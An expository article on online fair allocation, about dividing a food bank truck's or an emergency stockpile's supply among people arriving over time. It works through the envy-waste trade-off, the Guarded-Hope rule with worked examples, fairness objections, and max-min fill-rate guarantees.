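# Online fair allocation with unknown future arrivals: how much to hold back, and for whom

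## The problem of sharing a supply before everyone has arrived

Online fair allocation is the problem of dividing a limited supply among people who arrive over time, when each person must get a final amount before anyone knows how many more will come. In computer science, "online" means deciding while the data are still coming in. Computer scientists, economists and operations researchers study the problem, mostly with practical cases in mind, such as vaccines, psychiatric beds, processor time and food.

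The Food Bank of the Southern Tier of New York, for instance, runs a mobile pantry, a truck that hands out groceries at soup kitchens, car parks and apartment complexes. Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2020) describe how it works in *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands*. At each site, the operator sees who has come, decides how much to hand over, and drives on. Past visits give the operator only a rough idea of how many people will be waiting at later stops, and the truck usually carries less than everyone together would take. So the operator has to give people less than they want while trying to be fair to those the truck has not reached yet.

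According to WNBF's *Mobile Food Pantry Helps Southern Tier Residents*, a driver brought about 8,000 pounds of food to one monthly stop in Binghamton, enough for about 170 families, or some 47 pounds each. That load seems to have gone to a single car park, which suggests that the food bank decides much of the allocation in the warehouse, before anyone loads the truck. *Sequential Fair Allocation* (Sinclair, Jain and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper by much the same Cornell group, describes a schedule that fits this. Large shipments can reach the food bank two or three weeks apart, and the stock has to last through a fixed schedule of visits to some seventy locations before the next one arrives.

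Crowd sizes vary even in ordinary times. In 2019, visits to a senior apartment complex in Ithaca drew an average of 25.9 people, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3.3, or about 13 percent of the average. The largest site, in the town of Avoca, drew an average of 314.6, with a standard deviation of 57.3, or about 18 percent. Attendance can change much more in an emergency. My Hometown Today's *Food Bank of the Southern Tier* reports that a traditional mobile pantry served up to 150 households, while the distributions that replaced it during the COVID-19 pandemic served as many as 500 at a time.

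### The model

The allocator is whoever divides the supply. For the pantry, that is the food bank. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz, 2021) starts with the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had to ration medical equipment from the national stockpile in spring 2020 as different states came to need it at different times. The allocator could also be the scheduler of a shared computing cluster, which receives requests for processors all day.

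The allocator begins with a fixed supply, written $B$, and gets no refill. The supply has to last for $T$ rounds. A round is one step in the sequence, such as a stop on a delivery route, at which some people arrive and the allocator must serve them at once. In round $t$ the allocator counts the $N_t$ people present, chooses an amount $X_t$ for each of them, and moves on. The total can't exceed the supply, so

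$$N_1X_1 + N_2X_2 + \dots + N_TX_T \le B,$$

and $X_t$ may depend on the crowds so far but not on any crowd still to come. Whatever part of the remaining supply the allocator holds back for people who may still arrive is the reserve.

In this problem, each allocation is final, although real allocations can sometimes be revised. Manshadi and colleagues defend this assumption for emergencies, where a second shipment could arrive after the need has gone. A wave of infection may pass in a few weeks, while new ventilators take months to build. The pantry cannot revise Monday's allocations because the people from that stop have gone home.

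Models differ in what they assume the allocator knows about later arrivals. In their 2021 paper, Sinclair and colleagues assume that each round has a known probability distribution and that rounds are independent, so a long queue in Ithaca does not help predict demand in Avoca. Manshadi and colleagues allow demands to be correlated in any way, which suits an epidemic better. Other researchers give the allocator no distribution and look for rules with guarantees that hold for the worst possible sequence of arrivals. A real operator's knowledge is somewhere in between, and the operator can also call the next site to ask about demand.

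In one related problem, a warehouse takes in donations while it gives food out, so it can overflow as well as run out. Onyeze, Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments*, find that the balance between fairness and waste behaves quite differently in this case. In another, the people are present from the start and the goods arrive one by one, as in *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary* (2026). This problem tends to be easier when the arrivals are random, because later goods can make up for earlier unfairness.

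### What everyone would get in hindsight

If the allocator knew the size of every crowd in advance, dividing one good among people with equal claims would be easy. The total number of arrivals would be $N = N_1 + \dots + N_T$, and each person would get an equal share $B/N$ of the supply $B$. This is the only division that gives everyone the same amount and uses the whole supply. The amount $B/N$ is called the hindsight fair share.

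Researchers here use a more general standard from Varian's *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974). As Sinclair and colleagues state it, an allocation is fair if it is envy-free (nobody would rather have someone else's bundle than their own), Pareto efficient (no reallocation makes one person better off without making another worse off) and proportional (everybody likes their bundle at least as much as an equal share of everything).

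With several goods and different tastes, an equal split can fail this test. Suppose a vegetarian who has no use for meat and an omnivore who values a kilo of beans and a kilo of meat equally are sharing 12 kg of each. An equal split gives the vegetarian 6 kg of meat that will go uneaten. Maximizing the total number of useful kilos doesn't determine how to divide the food either, because the total would still be 24 if the omnivore took everything.

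The solution is to maximize the product of people's satisfactions, which economists call Nash social welfare. If the vegetarian gets $b$ kg of beans and the omnivore gets the other beans and all the meat, the product is $b(24 - b)$. Since there are only 12 kg of beans, the product is largest at $b = 12$, where the vegetarian gets all the beans and the omnivore gets all the meat. Neither would gain by swapping, and neither does worse than under the equal split. The product is zero if anyone is left with nothing, so the method never leaves one person with nothing to please another. When satisfaction rises in proportion to the amount received, the allocation with the largest product meets all three of Varian's conditions for any number of people and goods. A computer can find it quickly because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that standard methods can maximize.

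Varian's standard has limits, some of which Sinclair and colleagues list themselves. It treats everyone symmetrically, so it ignores that some people had more trouble than others getting to the queue. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (Averbakh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that kind of concern by giving each group a priority weight. It also drops the assumption that a supply can be divided into any amounts, which most work in the field makes, according to *Single-or-Sample* (2026). Ventilators can't be divided, and when two patients need the only one, no envy-free allocation puts it to use.

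When items can't be divided, it isn't always possible to guarantee each person an equal share of the value, so researchers often use a weaker guarantee called the maximin share. This is the most a person could secure by splitting the goods into one bundle per person and then taking the worst bundle. Suppose two people share three parcels, which one of them values at 5, 3 and 3. That person's best split puts the 5 in one bundle and the two 3s in the other. The worse bundle is worth 5, so the maximin share is 5. Half the total value would be 5.5, which no split of whole parcels can guarantee.

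### Why no rule can always hit the mark

When people arrive over time, an allocator can't always give everyone the hindsight fair share. Sinclair and colleagues prove this with an example that has one good and two rounds. In the first round, $N_1$ people arrive. In the second, two people arrive with probability $p$ and one person arrives otherwise, and the allocator knows $p$. An allocation with no envy and no leftovers must give everyone the hindsight fair share, which is $B/(N_1+1)$ if one more person comes and $B/(N_1+2)$ if two do. But the allocator has to choose $X_1$, the amount each person in the first round receives, before learning how many more will come. Since $X_1$ can't equal both shares, any rule produces envy or waste with probability at least the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$.

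The same argument works for any second crowd of uncertain size. Choosing $X_1$ at random doesn't help, because the result is still a single amount. Better statistics wouldn't help either, because the allocator in the proof already knows the odds.

Not knowing how much people will need causes the same problem as not knowing how many will arrive. Sinclair and colleagues (2020) describe a case with exactly two people, a supply of 2, and needs that may be high or low. Suppose a high need is 1.5, a low need is 0.5, and the first person's need is high. If the second person's need is also high, the fair division is 1 each. If it is low, the fair division is 1.5 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. Again, the allocator has to decide the first person's share without knowing what the second will need.

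### Measuring the miss

An allocator can treat everyone alike by giving nobody anything, or leave nothing over by dividing the entire supply among the first crowd, $B/N_1$ each. Neither rule would work at a food bank, so researchers need to measure how far a more sensible rule falls short of doing both. They mostly use three measures.

Hindsight envy is the largest gap between what two people actually received. Counterfactual envy is the largest gap between what a person received and the hindsight fair share. Waste is the supply left unallocated at the end, including anything spoiled. The names are easy to mix up, and the give-nothing rule is a good way to keep them apart: its hindsight envy is zero, because all the empty hands are equally empty, while its counterfactual envy is the full $B/N$ that each person should have had. (None of this is about feelings. "Envy" is a difference in amounts,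 or in how much use people get from them.)

Both kinds of envy are measured by the largest gap rather than the average. Onyeze and colleagues defend that choice with the example of a food bank that gives equal amounts on most days but closes on certain others. Its average gap may be small, but people who can come only on the days it is closed get nothing. The argument is good, but the measure has a drawback, since it gives the same result whether one person is a kilo short or eighty people are.

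### A truck with 120 kg

For example, a truck carries 120 kg of food to two stops. Forty people are waiting at the first, and either 20 or 80 will be at the second, with equal probability. Each person can use up to 2 kg. The size of the second crowd is harder to predict than the food bank's (the standard deviation is 60 percent of the average), but the arithmetic is simple.

If 20 people come to the second stop, the hindsight fair share is 120/60, or 2 kg. If 80 come, it is 120/120, or 1 kg.

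A person's fill rate is the fraction of their demand that the allocation meets, so someone who needs 2 kg and gets 1 kg has a fill rate of one half. Everyone in the example needs the same amount, so equal kilos give equal fill rates. This would not hold if some households needed 4 kg, which is why Manshadi and colleagues build their rule around fill rates. Supply scarcity, written $\mu$, is expected total demand divided by supply. On average 90 people come and want 180 kg in total, so with a 120 kg supply, $\mu = 180/120 = 1.5$.

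Now suppose the allocator gives 2 kg to each person at the first stop. That takes 80 kg and leaves a reserve of 40 kg. If 20 more people come, they also get 2 kg each and nothing is left over. If 80 more come, they get only 0.5 kg each, a quarter of what people at the first stop got, just because the truck reached them later.

Giving each person 1 kg at the first stop leaves 80 kg. If 80 people come to the second stop, each can also get 1 kg, with nothing left over. If only 20 come, the allocator has to choose again. Giving them 2 kg each, the most they can use, leaves 40 kg on the truck and gives each of them 1 kg more than each person got at the first stop. Giving them 1 kg each treats everyone equally but leaves 60 kg.

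| First stop gets | Then come | Second stop gets | Hindsight envy | Counterfactual envy | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 20 people | 2 kg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 kg | 80 people | 0.5 kg | 1.5 kg | 1 kg | 0 |
| 1 kg | 20 people | 2 kg | 1 kg | 1 kg | 40 kg |
| 1 kg | 20 people | 1 kg | 0 | 1 kg | 60 kg |
| 1 kg | 80 people | 1 kg | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counterfactual envy is 1 kg in both rows where the truck keeps food back and only 20 people come. The first 40 people received half of what they could have had, and the allocator cannot correct this at the second stop.

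Whether a rule seems fair also depends on when we judge it. We can judge it ex post, by the outcome that occurred, or ex ante, by the expected outcome before anyone knows the arrivals. Suppose an allocator gives each person 1 kg at the first stop and as much as they can use at the second. Ex ante, people at the second stop are equally likely to get 2 kg or 1 kg, an average of 1.5 kg, so the rule favours them. Ex post, on a day when 80 people come, people at both stops get 1 kg each, so the rule favours nobody. Sinclair and colleagues distrust ex ante judgements, and point out that one unit for certain and a one-in-ten chance of ten units are identical ex ante.

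Amounts between 1 and 2 kg miss the hindsight fair share in both cases, though by less. Suppose each person at the first stop gets $x$ kg and the second stop gets as much of the rest as it can use. If 20 people come, they get 2 kg each and $80 - 40x$ kg goes to waste. If 80 come, they get $1.5 - 0.5x$ kg each, which is $1.5x - 1.5$ kg less than each person at the first stop got. So every extra 100 g per person at the first stop prevents 4 kg of waste if 20 people come to the second, but widens the gap by 150 g if 80 come. Longer routes have the same conflict. Sinclair and colleagues prove that beyond a certain point, less envy always means more waste.

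## The case for nearly equal amounts

Sinclair and colleagues think the allocator should settle this conflict explicitly. In their view, nobody should get much less than others just because the truck reached them late, so amounts should stay close to one another and to the hindsight fair share. The allocator chooses the largest allowable gap, $L$, and accepts the resulting waste.

Earlier researchers mostly chose one quantity to maximize, such as the smallest share anyone gets or the product of everyone's satisfactions. Sinclair and colleagues object that choosing the quantity already fixes a balance between envy and waste. An allocation can also score well while treating some individuals badly. Suppose 999 people out of 1,000 get their hindsight fair share and the last one gets half. The geometric mean of their satisfactions (the thousandth root of the product) falls by only 0.07 percent.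 An allocator could treat 14 people this badly and still stay within 1 percent of the best possible score.

The allocator could minimize a weighted sum of envy and waste. But envy depends on every amount given so far, so the computation needed to find the best rule grows exponentially with the number of stops, and that rule may be hard to interpret. Sinclair and colleagues instead determine which combinations of envy and waste are possible, and give a simple rule that can achieve any of them, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

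### Three limits

Their results describe what happens as the number of stops $T$ grows and the supply grows in proportion to the expected number of people, so that the average amount per person stays the same. At least one person comes to every stop, and the number of people at each stop differs from its average by at most a fixed number. "Of order $1/\sqrt{T}$" means proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

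The first limit is that no rule can push counterfactual envy below order $1/\sqrt{T}$. The average total head count is proportional to $T$, and the actual total typically differs from it by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, because large and small crowds partly cancel out. The hindsight fair share $B/N$ therefore varies from one trip to the next by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. As in the two-round example, the allocator must set the first stop's amount before learning whether this trip's share will be high or low.

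Suppose each stop draws 2.5 people on average, with a standard deviation of 1.22, as in the simplest of the group's simulations. Over 100 stops the total is 250 people, give or take 12, or about 5 percent. Over 10,000 stops it is 25,000, give or take 122, or about half a percent. The allocator can therefore come much closer to the hindsight fair share on a long route than on a short one, but can't be sure of matching it exactly.

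The second limit links counterfactual envy to waste. If the allocator keeps counterfactual envy within $L$ on nearly every trip, then on a fixed fraction of trips

$$\text{waste} \ \ge\ C\,\min\!\left(\sqrt{T},\ \frac{1}{L}\right),$$

where $C$ depends on how much the crowds vary and on the average amount per person, and hardly at all on $T$.

The proof considers how much the truck must still carry late in the route. Ignoring constants, when $R$ stops remain, about $R$ more people will come on average, with a reasonable chance of $\sqrt{R}$ more than that. The allocator can't yet tell how many will come but has promised everyone nearly the same amount, so the truck must still hold enough for $R + \sqrt{R}$ people. If only $R$ people come, the allocator can give each of them at most about $L$ extra without breaking the promise. This uses up at most $LR$, so at least $\sqrt{R} - LR$ stays on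 the truck.

This holds for every $R$, so the allocator faces the worst case. The difference $\sqrt{R} - LR$ is largest at $R = 1/(4L^2)$, where it equals $1/(4L)$. With $L = 0.1$, the worst case is the last 25 stops. The truck carries a margin for 5 extra people, and an average crowd can absorb half of it, leaving 2.5 units. With $L = 0.01$, the worst case is the last 2,500 stops, and 25 units remain. If $L$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt{T}$, the route has fewer than $1/(4L^2)$ stops, and the limit levels off at order $\sqrt{T}$.

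Sinclair and colleagues put the chance of such a trip at about 1/12 or more. The last step of their argument requires the allocator's guarantee to hold with probability at least 23/24, rather than the 7/8 they state, but the rest of the argument is unaffected.

The third limit is the same bound with hindsight envy in place of counterfactual envy. It might seem that an allocator could escape the second limit by treating everyone alike and ignoring the hindsight fair share. Sinclair and colleagues rule this out with a short inequality that holds for any allocation of a single good:

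$$\text{counterfactual envy} - \frac{\text{waste}}{N} \ \le\ \text{hindsight envy}\ \le\ 2 \times \text{counterfactual envy}.$$

The right-hand side holds because two people who are each within some distance of the same target can differ by at most twice that distance. The left-hand side holds because, if everyone gets about the same amount and that amount is too small, the shortfall is left over as waste. In the 120 kg example, an allocator who gives 1 kg to all 60 people has no hindsight envy, counterfactual envy of 1 kg and waste of 60 kg, so the left-hand side is $1 - 60/60 = 0$. An allocator with low hindsight envy and little waste must therefore also have low counterfactual envy, and the second limit applies.

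With $T = 10{,}000$ and constants ignored, envy $L$ of 0.01 corresponds to waste of 100 units, and envy of 0.1 to waste of 10. If there is one person per stop and one unit per person, those are 1 percent and 0.1 percent of the supply. Above 0.01, each further increase in envy saves less. Raising $L$ from 0.01 to 0.02 saves 50 units, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 saves only 5. Below 0.01, making amounts exactly equal adds almost no waste, because waste is of order 100 either way.

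### Guarded-Hope

Guarded-Hope is the group's rule for reaching this trade-off. "Hope" stands for "histogram of preference estimates", and the guards are a lower and an upper limit on what the allocator gives. For one good, it works as follows.

Before setting out, the allocator makes a high estimate of the total head count by adding a safety margin to the expected number, $\mathbb{E}[N]$. Dividing the supply by that estimate gives the lower amount, $\underline{X}$, which the allocator can almost certainly give everyone. Dividing it by a lower head count gives the upper amount, $\overline{X}$, with that head count chosen so that $\overline{X}$ is $L$ above $\underline{X}$. If $L$ is large enough compared with the uncertainty about the total head count, the hindsight fair share will almost always lie between the two amounts.

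At each stop $t$, the allocator counts the $N_t$ people present and checks whether the remaining supply $B_t$ passes a test:

$$B_t \ \ge\ N_t\,\overline{X} + \underline{X}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[N_{>t}] + \text{margin}_t\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[N_{>t}]$ is the number of people the allocator expects at later stops, and the margin raises it to a high estimate. The test is whether the allocator could give everyone present the upper amount and still have enough to give the lower amount to that many people later. If so, everyone present gets the upper amount. Otherwise, they get the lower amount. If the truck can't cover even that, the allocator splits what is left among them, but this happens only if the estimates were too low.

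As long as the high estimates hold, the allocator never runs out. At the start, the supply is enough to give everyone the lower amount. Giving the lower amount at a stop uses only what the allocator had set aside for the people there, and the allocator gives the upper amount only when the test shows that enough would be left to give everyone later on the route the lower amount.

Suppose the truck has a route of 100 stops with the crowds described earlier and carries 250 units, one per expected person. The margin is two standard deviations, which is 24.5 people at the start, so the lower amount is 250/274.5, or 0.91. With $L = 0.1$, the upper amount is 1.01. If two people come to the first stop, the test requires 249.6 units, so they get the upper amount. If three come, it requires 250.6, more than the truck carries, so they get the lower amount.

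The margin shrinks along the route because fewer stops remain where the crowd could be unexpectedly large, so the allocator can release some of the reserve. If crowds are average at every stop, the allocator gives the upper amount at a little under half of the early stops and at all of the last 20 or so, and ends with about 5 units. Giving everyone 0.91 would leave 22. Widening $L$ to 0.22 cuts the leftover from about 5 units to between 2 and 3.

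Much of the gain comes from keeping the lower amount tight and using the permitted gap only to give more. An allocator could instead use the gap to make the lower amount more cautious and give that amount to everyone. Suppose $T = 1{,}000$ and the allocator accepts a gap of $L = T^{-1/3}$, or 0.1. Giving everyone 0.1 less than the hindsight fair share wastes about 100 units, or $T \cdot T^{-1/3} = T^{2/3}$ in general. Guarded-Hope wastes about $1/L = T^{1/3}$, or 10 units. The cautious rule also wastes more than a fixed amount with a tight margin, which wastes about $\sqrt{T}$, or 32 units.

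The main theorem is that, with high probability, Guarded-Hope keeps hindsight envy within order $L$, counterfactual envy within order $\max(1/\sqrt{T}, L)$ and waste within order $\min(\sqrt{T}, 1/L)$, which matches the limits. The waste bound holds because the allocator last falls back on the lower amount within roughly the final $1/L^2$ stops, when the margin for later arrivals is down to about the square root of that number, or $1/L$. One sentence in the introduction misprints the waste bound as the maximum of $\sqrt{T}$ and $1/L$, and the 2022 journal version by Sinclair and colleagues has the same misprint. With the maximum, accepting more envy would never bring waste below $\sqrt{T}$.

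Sinclair and colleagues also suggest tossing a coin between $L = 0$ and $L = 1/\sqrt{T}$ to lower expected waste when the allocator wants very little envy. This seems to be a mistake, because they count the waste at $L = 1/\sqrt{T}$ as $1/\sqrt{T}$, whereas their theorem gives a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. With that figure, tossing a coin does not reduce expected waste on this scale.

With several goods, the allocator computes a lower and an upper bundle for each type of person by maximizing Nash social welfare twice, once for each head count, and then runs the test separately for each good. The allocator does the heavy computing before the truck leaves, so an operator needs only a list of the two bundles for each type and a running total to apply the rule.

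The constants the theory leaves out matter on routes as short as a real food bank's. The proofs use a more cautious margin than two standard deviations. Suppose each stop draws 2.5 people on average, and the number never differs from that average by more than 2. For 95 percent confidence in every estimate along a 100-stop route, the formula in the proofs requires a margin of about 78 people. That reduces the lower amount from 0.91 to 0.76, and an allocator who gave it to everyone would waste nearly a quarter of the supply on an average trip. A food bank would probably do better to estimate the margin from its own records.

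### Simulated trips from the Southern Tier

Sinclair and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated settings, running each experiment 200 times. Two of the settings are synthetic. One has a single good and a single type of person, and the other has three goods and five types of people with invented tastes.

The other two settings use the food bank's 2019 records, which give the mean and variance of attendance at each site but no figures for individual visits. So the group picked sites at random and drew the size of each crowd from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that site's mean and variance. One setting has a single good. The other has five goods (cereal, pasta, prepared meals, rice and meat) and three types of people: vegetarians (25 percent), omnivores (30 percent) and people who can use only prepared food (45 percent).

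The researchers had no data on how much people value each food, so they used prices from a market that distributes food to pantries across the United States. Some of the resulting values are odd. An omnivore values a unit of cereal at 3.9 and a unit of meat at 1.9. In the appendix, the "prepared-food only" group values pasta and rice as highly as omnivores do, which doesn't fit its name.

They compared Guarded-Hope, with $L$ set to $T^{-1/2}$ and $T^{-1/3}$, against a static rule that gives everyone the lower amount and two re-solving rules. The re-solving rules recalculate the share at every stop, treating the expected number of later arrivals as certain. One divides the remaining supply by the number of people present plus the number expected later, and the other divides the original supply by the number served so far plus the number expected later.

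Guarded-Hope left less waste than the static rule. Increasing $L$ reduced waste further but raised counterfactual envy, as the theory predicts. The re-solving rules left even less waste, but Sinclair and colleagues report that these rules did poorly on the study's fairness measures. One likely reason is that the share can change at every stop, and an allocator determined to empty the truck may give the last crowd a very large or very small amount.

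In 2020, Sinclair and colleagues had themselves recommended rules that replace unknown crowds with their expected size. They reported that these rules gave allocations close to the one that is fair in hindsight, with little difference between early and late arrivals. The re-solving rules in the later paper are of this kind. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the earlier experiments measured the expected distance from the fair allocation and the later ones compared the rules on six measures. But the ranking of the rules evidently depends on which measures the allocator cares about.

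In all four settings, the simulated crowds came from the same distributions the allocator used to plan, so its forecasts were right by construction. The simulations therefore support the theorem under its own assumptions, but they don't test a surge like the one in 2020, or a long queue at one stop that signals long queues at the next. Sinclair and colleagues also didn't compare the rule with what the food bank's staff actually handed out, so this work doesn't show whether Guarded-Hope would improve on an experienced operator. They call the experiments a proof of concept, which seems right.

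### The truck with 120 kg

In the running example, 40 people are at the first stop and either 20 or 80 will be at the second. The high estimate is 80, so the lower amount is 120/(40 + 80) = 1 kg and the upper amount is $1 + L$.

Giving the upper amount to all 40 people at the first stop would take $40(1 + L)$ kg, and the allocator must also keep 80 kg for the second stop. The total, $120 + 40L$ kg, is more than the truck holds for any $L$ above zero, so the first 40 people get 1 kg each.

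If 80 people come to the second stop, they also get 1 kg each, and both kinds of envy are zero, as is the waste. If 20 come, the truck has 80 kg and nobody else to save it for, so each person gets the upper amount of $1 + L$ kg, up to the 2 kg they can use. The waste is $80 - 20(1 + L)$, or $60 - 20L$ kg.

| Accepted gap $L$ | Each person at a small second stop gets | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 kg | 60 kg |
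| 0.5 kg | 1.5 kg | 50 kg |
| 1 kg | 2 kg | 40 kg |

Guarded-Hope does poorly here. Even with the largest useful gap, the allocator wastes a third of the food when the second crowd is small, and counterfactual envy is then 1 kg for any $L$. With only two stops, the allocator learns the size of the second crowd when only 20 people are left to benefit. On a long route, it would learn the crowd sizes gradually and could share the spare food among many more people.

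The re-solving rule treats the second crowd as its average, 50 people. Each person at the first stop therefore gets 120/90, or 1.33 kg, which leaves 66.7 kg. If 20 people come next, they get 2 kg each and 26.7 kg goes to waste. If 80 come, they get 0.83 kg each, half a kilo less than the people at the first stop. Guarded-Hope never gives people at the second stop less than those at the first, but it wastes 40 kg when only 20 come. An allocator who would accept the half-kilo gap when 80 come in order to waste 13 kg less when 20 come should prefer the re-solving rule.

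The odds of a large crowd matter as well. If a crowd of 80 came only once in a hundred trips, a high estimate of 20 would be right 99 percent of the time. Each person at the first stop would then get 2 kg, and nothing would go to waste on 99 trips out of 100. On the other trip, each person in the second crowd would get 0.5 kg. So the allocator has to choose how often the estimate can be wrong, as well as $L$.

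### Objections

Sinclair and colleagues take their standard of fairness from Varian, and some critics question that standard. In *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025) recount the economist Robert Sugden's 1984 complaint that Varian's theory offers very little explanation of why the properties it requires are desirable. Varian himself presented them as a minimal requirement, since they take account only of people's preferences and the total to be divided.

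Sinclair and colleagues have a partial reply to Sugden, which is that Varian's conditions together rule out many natural but unfair rules, such as maximizing the sum of satisfactions. But this assumes that those rules are unfair, and Sugden could ask why they are.

The food bank suggests a better answer, because a person's place on the route is a matter of luck. People at the second stop did nothing to deserve less than people at the first. This is a reason to object to gaps between stops, whether or not Varian's theory is right in general. The reason is weaker when people can choose when to arrive, as they can when they submit jobs to a shared computer.

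Holcombe, in *Absence of envy does not imply fairness*, objects that the no-envy test is based only on the outcome, not on how people arrived at it. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues worry that removing all envy could discourage effort if some people contributed more than others. Neither objection has much force at a food pantry, where the people in the queue didn't produce the food. But the process does matter when someone decides which sites the truck visits and in what order, and Sinclair and colleagues take that schedule as given.

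Hervés-Beloso and colleagues propose that envy should count only between people who started with the same resources. If "resources" means claims on the truck's load, everyone starts with none and the proposal changes nothing. If it includes what people have at home, a visitor with an empty cupboard would have no valid complaint about getting less than a visitor with a full one, which is an odd result for a charity.

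A more practical objection is that keeping amounts nearly equal can waste food. In this model people can always use more food, so the allocator could always empty the truck at the last stop, and food is wasted only when the allocator holds it back to avoid giving the last crowd more than the others. That food would help the people at the last stop, and keeping it from them helps nobody at the earlier ones. Philosophers call this kind of worry the levelling-down objection. Manshadi and colleagues don't penalize giving everything that remains to the last stop, but Sinclair and colleagues do, and regard this as a strength of their approach.

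The levelling-down objection seems strong when the allocator will throw the leftovers away. It is weaker when the food can go on the next truck and help someone else, though the model treats both cases alike. An allocator who accepts the objection can choose a large $L$, but this also protects latecomers less, because the same $L$ limits how far anyone can fall behind.

Part of the difficulty is that a single comparison can determine the whole measure. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues describe an alternative from the economist William Thomson, who argued in 1982 that people care about what others get on average. Suppose 40 people get 1 kg each at the first stop and 20 people get 2 kg each at the second. By the usual measure, each person at the first stop is 1 kg behind, but they are only 0.34 kg behind the average of the other 59 people, who got 79 kg in total. Under Thomson's test, the allocator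 could give a small last crowd much more at the same level of envy. But a small group that did badly would also have less effect on everyone else's comparisons, so it would need some separate protection.

The theory also assumes that satisfaction rises in proportion to the amount received, so a tenth kilo is worth as much as the first. This rules out people like those in the running example who can use only 2 kg, and goods that are more useful together, such as pasta and sauce. Sinclair and colleagues say that their method extends to other kinds of preferences as long as a computer can still find the fair allocation, but they leave open whether the limits on envy and waste stay the same.

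The allocator must also know the distribution of crowds, or at least have reliable high estimates of later arrivals. The crowds need not be independent, and the allocator can update the estimates along the way or phone ahead. But the uncertainty about the rest of the route must shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of stops left. If an epidemic doubles every crowd, large and small crowds no longer cancel out, and margins calculated from ordinary trips will be far too small.

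Finally, equal amounts may not be fair to people with unequal needs. A household of five and a person living alone get the same bundle if they have the same tastes, because the model includes which foods people prefer but not how much they need. Sinclair and colleagues defend this for food banks, arguing that everyone can use all the food they get. That may be true, but the fifth kilo probably matters more to the household of five. An allocator could count the household as five people, which works if need is proportional to size and the food bank knows the sizes. Manshadi and colleagues account for need by comparing fill rates instead of amounts.

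## The case for protecting the worst-served

Sinclair and colleagues compare the amounts that people receive. Other researchers compare the share of each person's need that the allocator meets, and think the allocator should make the lowest share as high as possible. By this measure, a household that needs 4 kg and gets 2 kg does as well as one that needs 2 kg and gets 1 kg.

Lien, Iravani and Smilowitz (2014), in *Sequential Resource Allocation for Nonprofit Operations*, brought this aim to food delivery. Their driver visits customers in turn and learns each one's demand only on arrival. A rule that maximized profit could serve those customers very unequally, so they chose a different quantity to maximize. For each day that might occur, they take the lowest fill rate among the customers. The average of that figure over all possible days is the expected minimum fill rate. If claimant $i$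 needs $d_i$ and receives $x_i$, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i \frac{x_i}{d_i}\Big].$$

Lien and colleagues argue that scoring an allocation by its worst-served customer balances fairness with low waste. The score falls if the allocator favours some customers and leaves less for the others, and it is also low if everybody gets equally little.

Dynamic programming finds the best rule by working backwards from the last stop. The computer finds the best decision there for every amount of food that might be left, then uses those answers to find the best decision at the stop before, and so on. Under the best rule in *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (Gao, Iravani and Sinclair, 2026), the driver meets a small demand in full and a larger one only in part.

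The order of the stops also matters. Gao and colleagues prove, for some simple cases, that the truck should first visit the sites where demand has the highest coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) and leave any site with known demand until last. In the running example, if the truck went first to the site where 20 or 80 people come, the driver would know the total before handing out any food and could give everyone the hindsight fair share of 2 kg or 1 kg. But an allocator can't always choose the order. An epidemic, for example, reaches one state before another regardless of what the stockpile agency would prefer.

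### Why shares of need

Manshadi and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They want allocations in proportion to need rather than in equal amounts. Suppose an agency has 600 ventilators, one state needs 1,000 and another needs 200. If the agency keeps the amounts as equal as it can, the small state gets all 200 it needs and the large one gets 400, or 40 percent of its need. If the agency instead meets the same share of each state's need, the small state gets 100 and the large one gets 500, which is half of what each needs. If each ventilator serves one patient, meeting equal shares of need gives every patient the same chance of getting one, whichever state they live in.

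Manshadi and colleagues say that raising the lowest fill rate is in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions rather than a delivery round, so the comparison is loose. The practical argument is that focusing on the lowest fill rate combines fairness and efficiency. Maximizing the sum of fill rates could leave somebody with nothing, and requiring equal fill rates would let an allocator give everyone equally little.

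The approach depends on knowing what people need, and claimants may exaggerate. Manshadi and colleagues acknowledge earlier research showing that proportional sharing can reward buyers who inflate their orders. They reply that in a disaster the agency can check what a state needs, and that US law punishes false claims. A food pantry operator can count the people in the queue but would find it harder to check how much each household needs.

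### The limit on any rule

Manshadi and colleagues then ask how high an expected minimum fill rate an allocator can guarantee when needs may be correlated in any way. If total need were certain to be 1.5 times the supply, no rule could guarantee more than 2/3. They therefore measure each rule against a benchmark of $\min(1, 1/\mu)$, where the supply scarcity $\mu$ is average total need divided by supply. The benchmark is the fill rate everyone could have if total need always equalled its average.

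A rule's ex-post guarantee is the fraction of this benchmark that its expected minimum fill rate is sure to reach, however unfavourable the distribution of needs. With $n$ claimants, Manshadi and colleagues prove that no rule can have a guarantee above

$$\kappa(\mu,n)=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{n}{2(n+1)}\,\mu & \text{if } \mu<1,\\[2mm] \mu-\dfrac{n}{2(n+1)}\,\mu^2 & \text{if } 1\le\mu<\dfrac{n+1}{n},\\[2mm] \dfrac{n+1}{2n} & \text{if } \mu\ge\dfrac{n+1}{n}.\end{cases}$$

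| Claimants | Need averages half the supply ($\mu=0.5$) | Need averages the whole supply ($\mu=1$) | Need well above supply ($\mu\ge\frac{n+1}{n}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Very many | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The limit is lowest when expected need equals supply, and it falls as the number of claimants grows. Once need is well above supply, further scarcity does not change the limit, because the benchmark already accounts for it.

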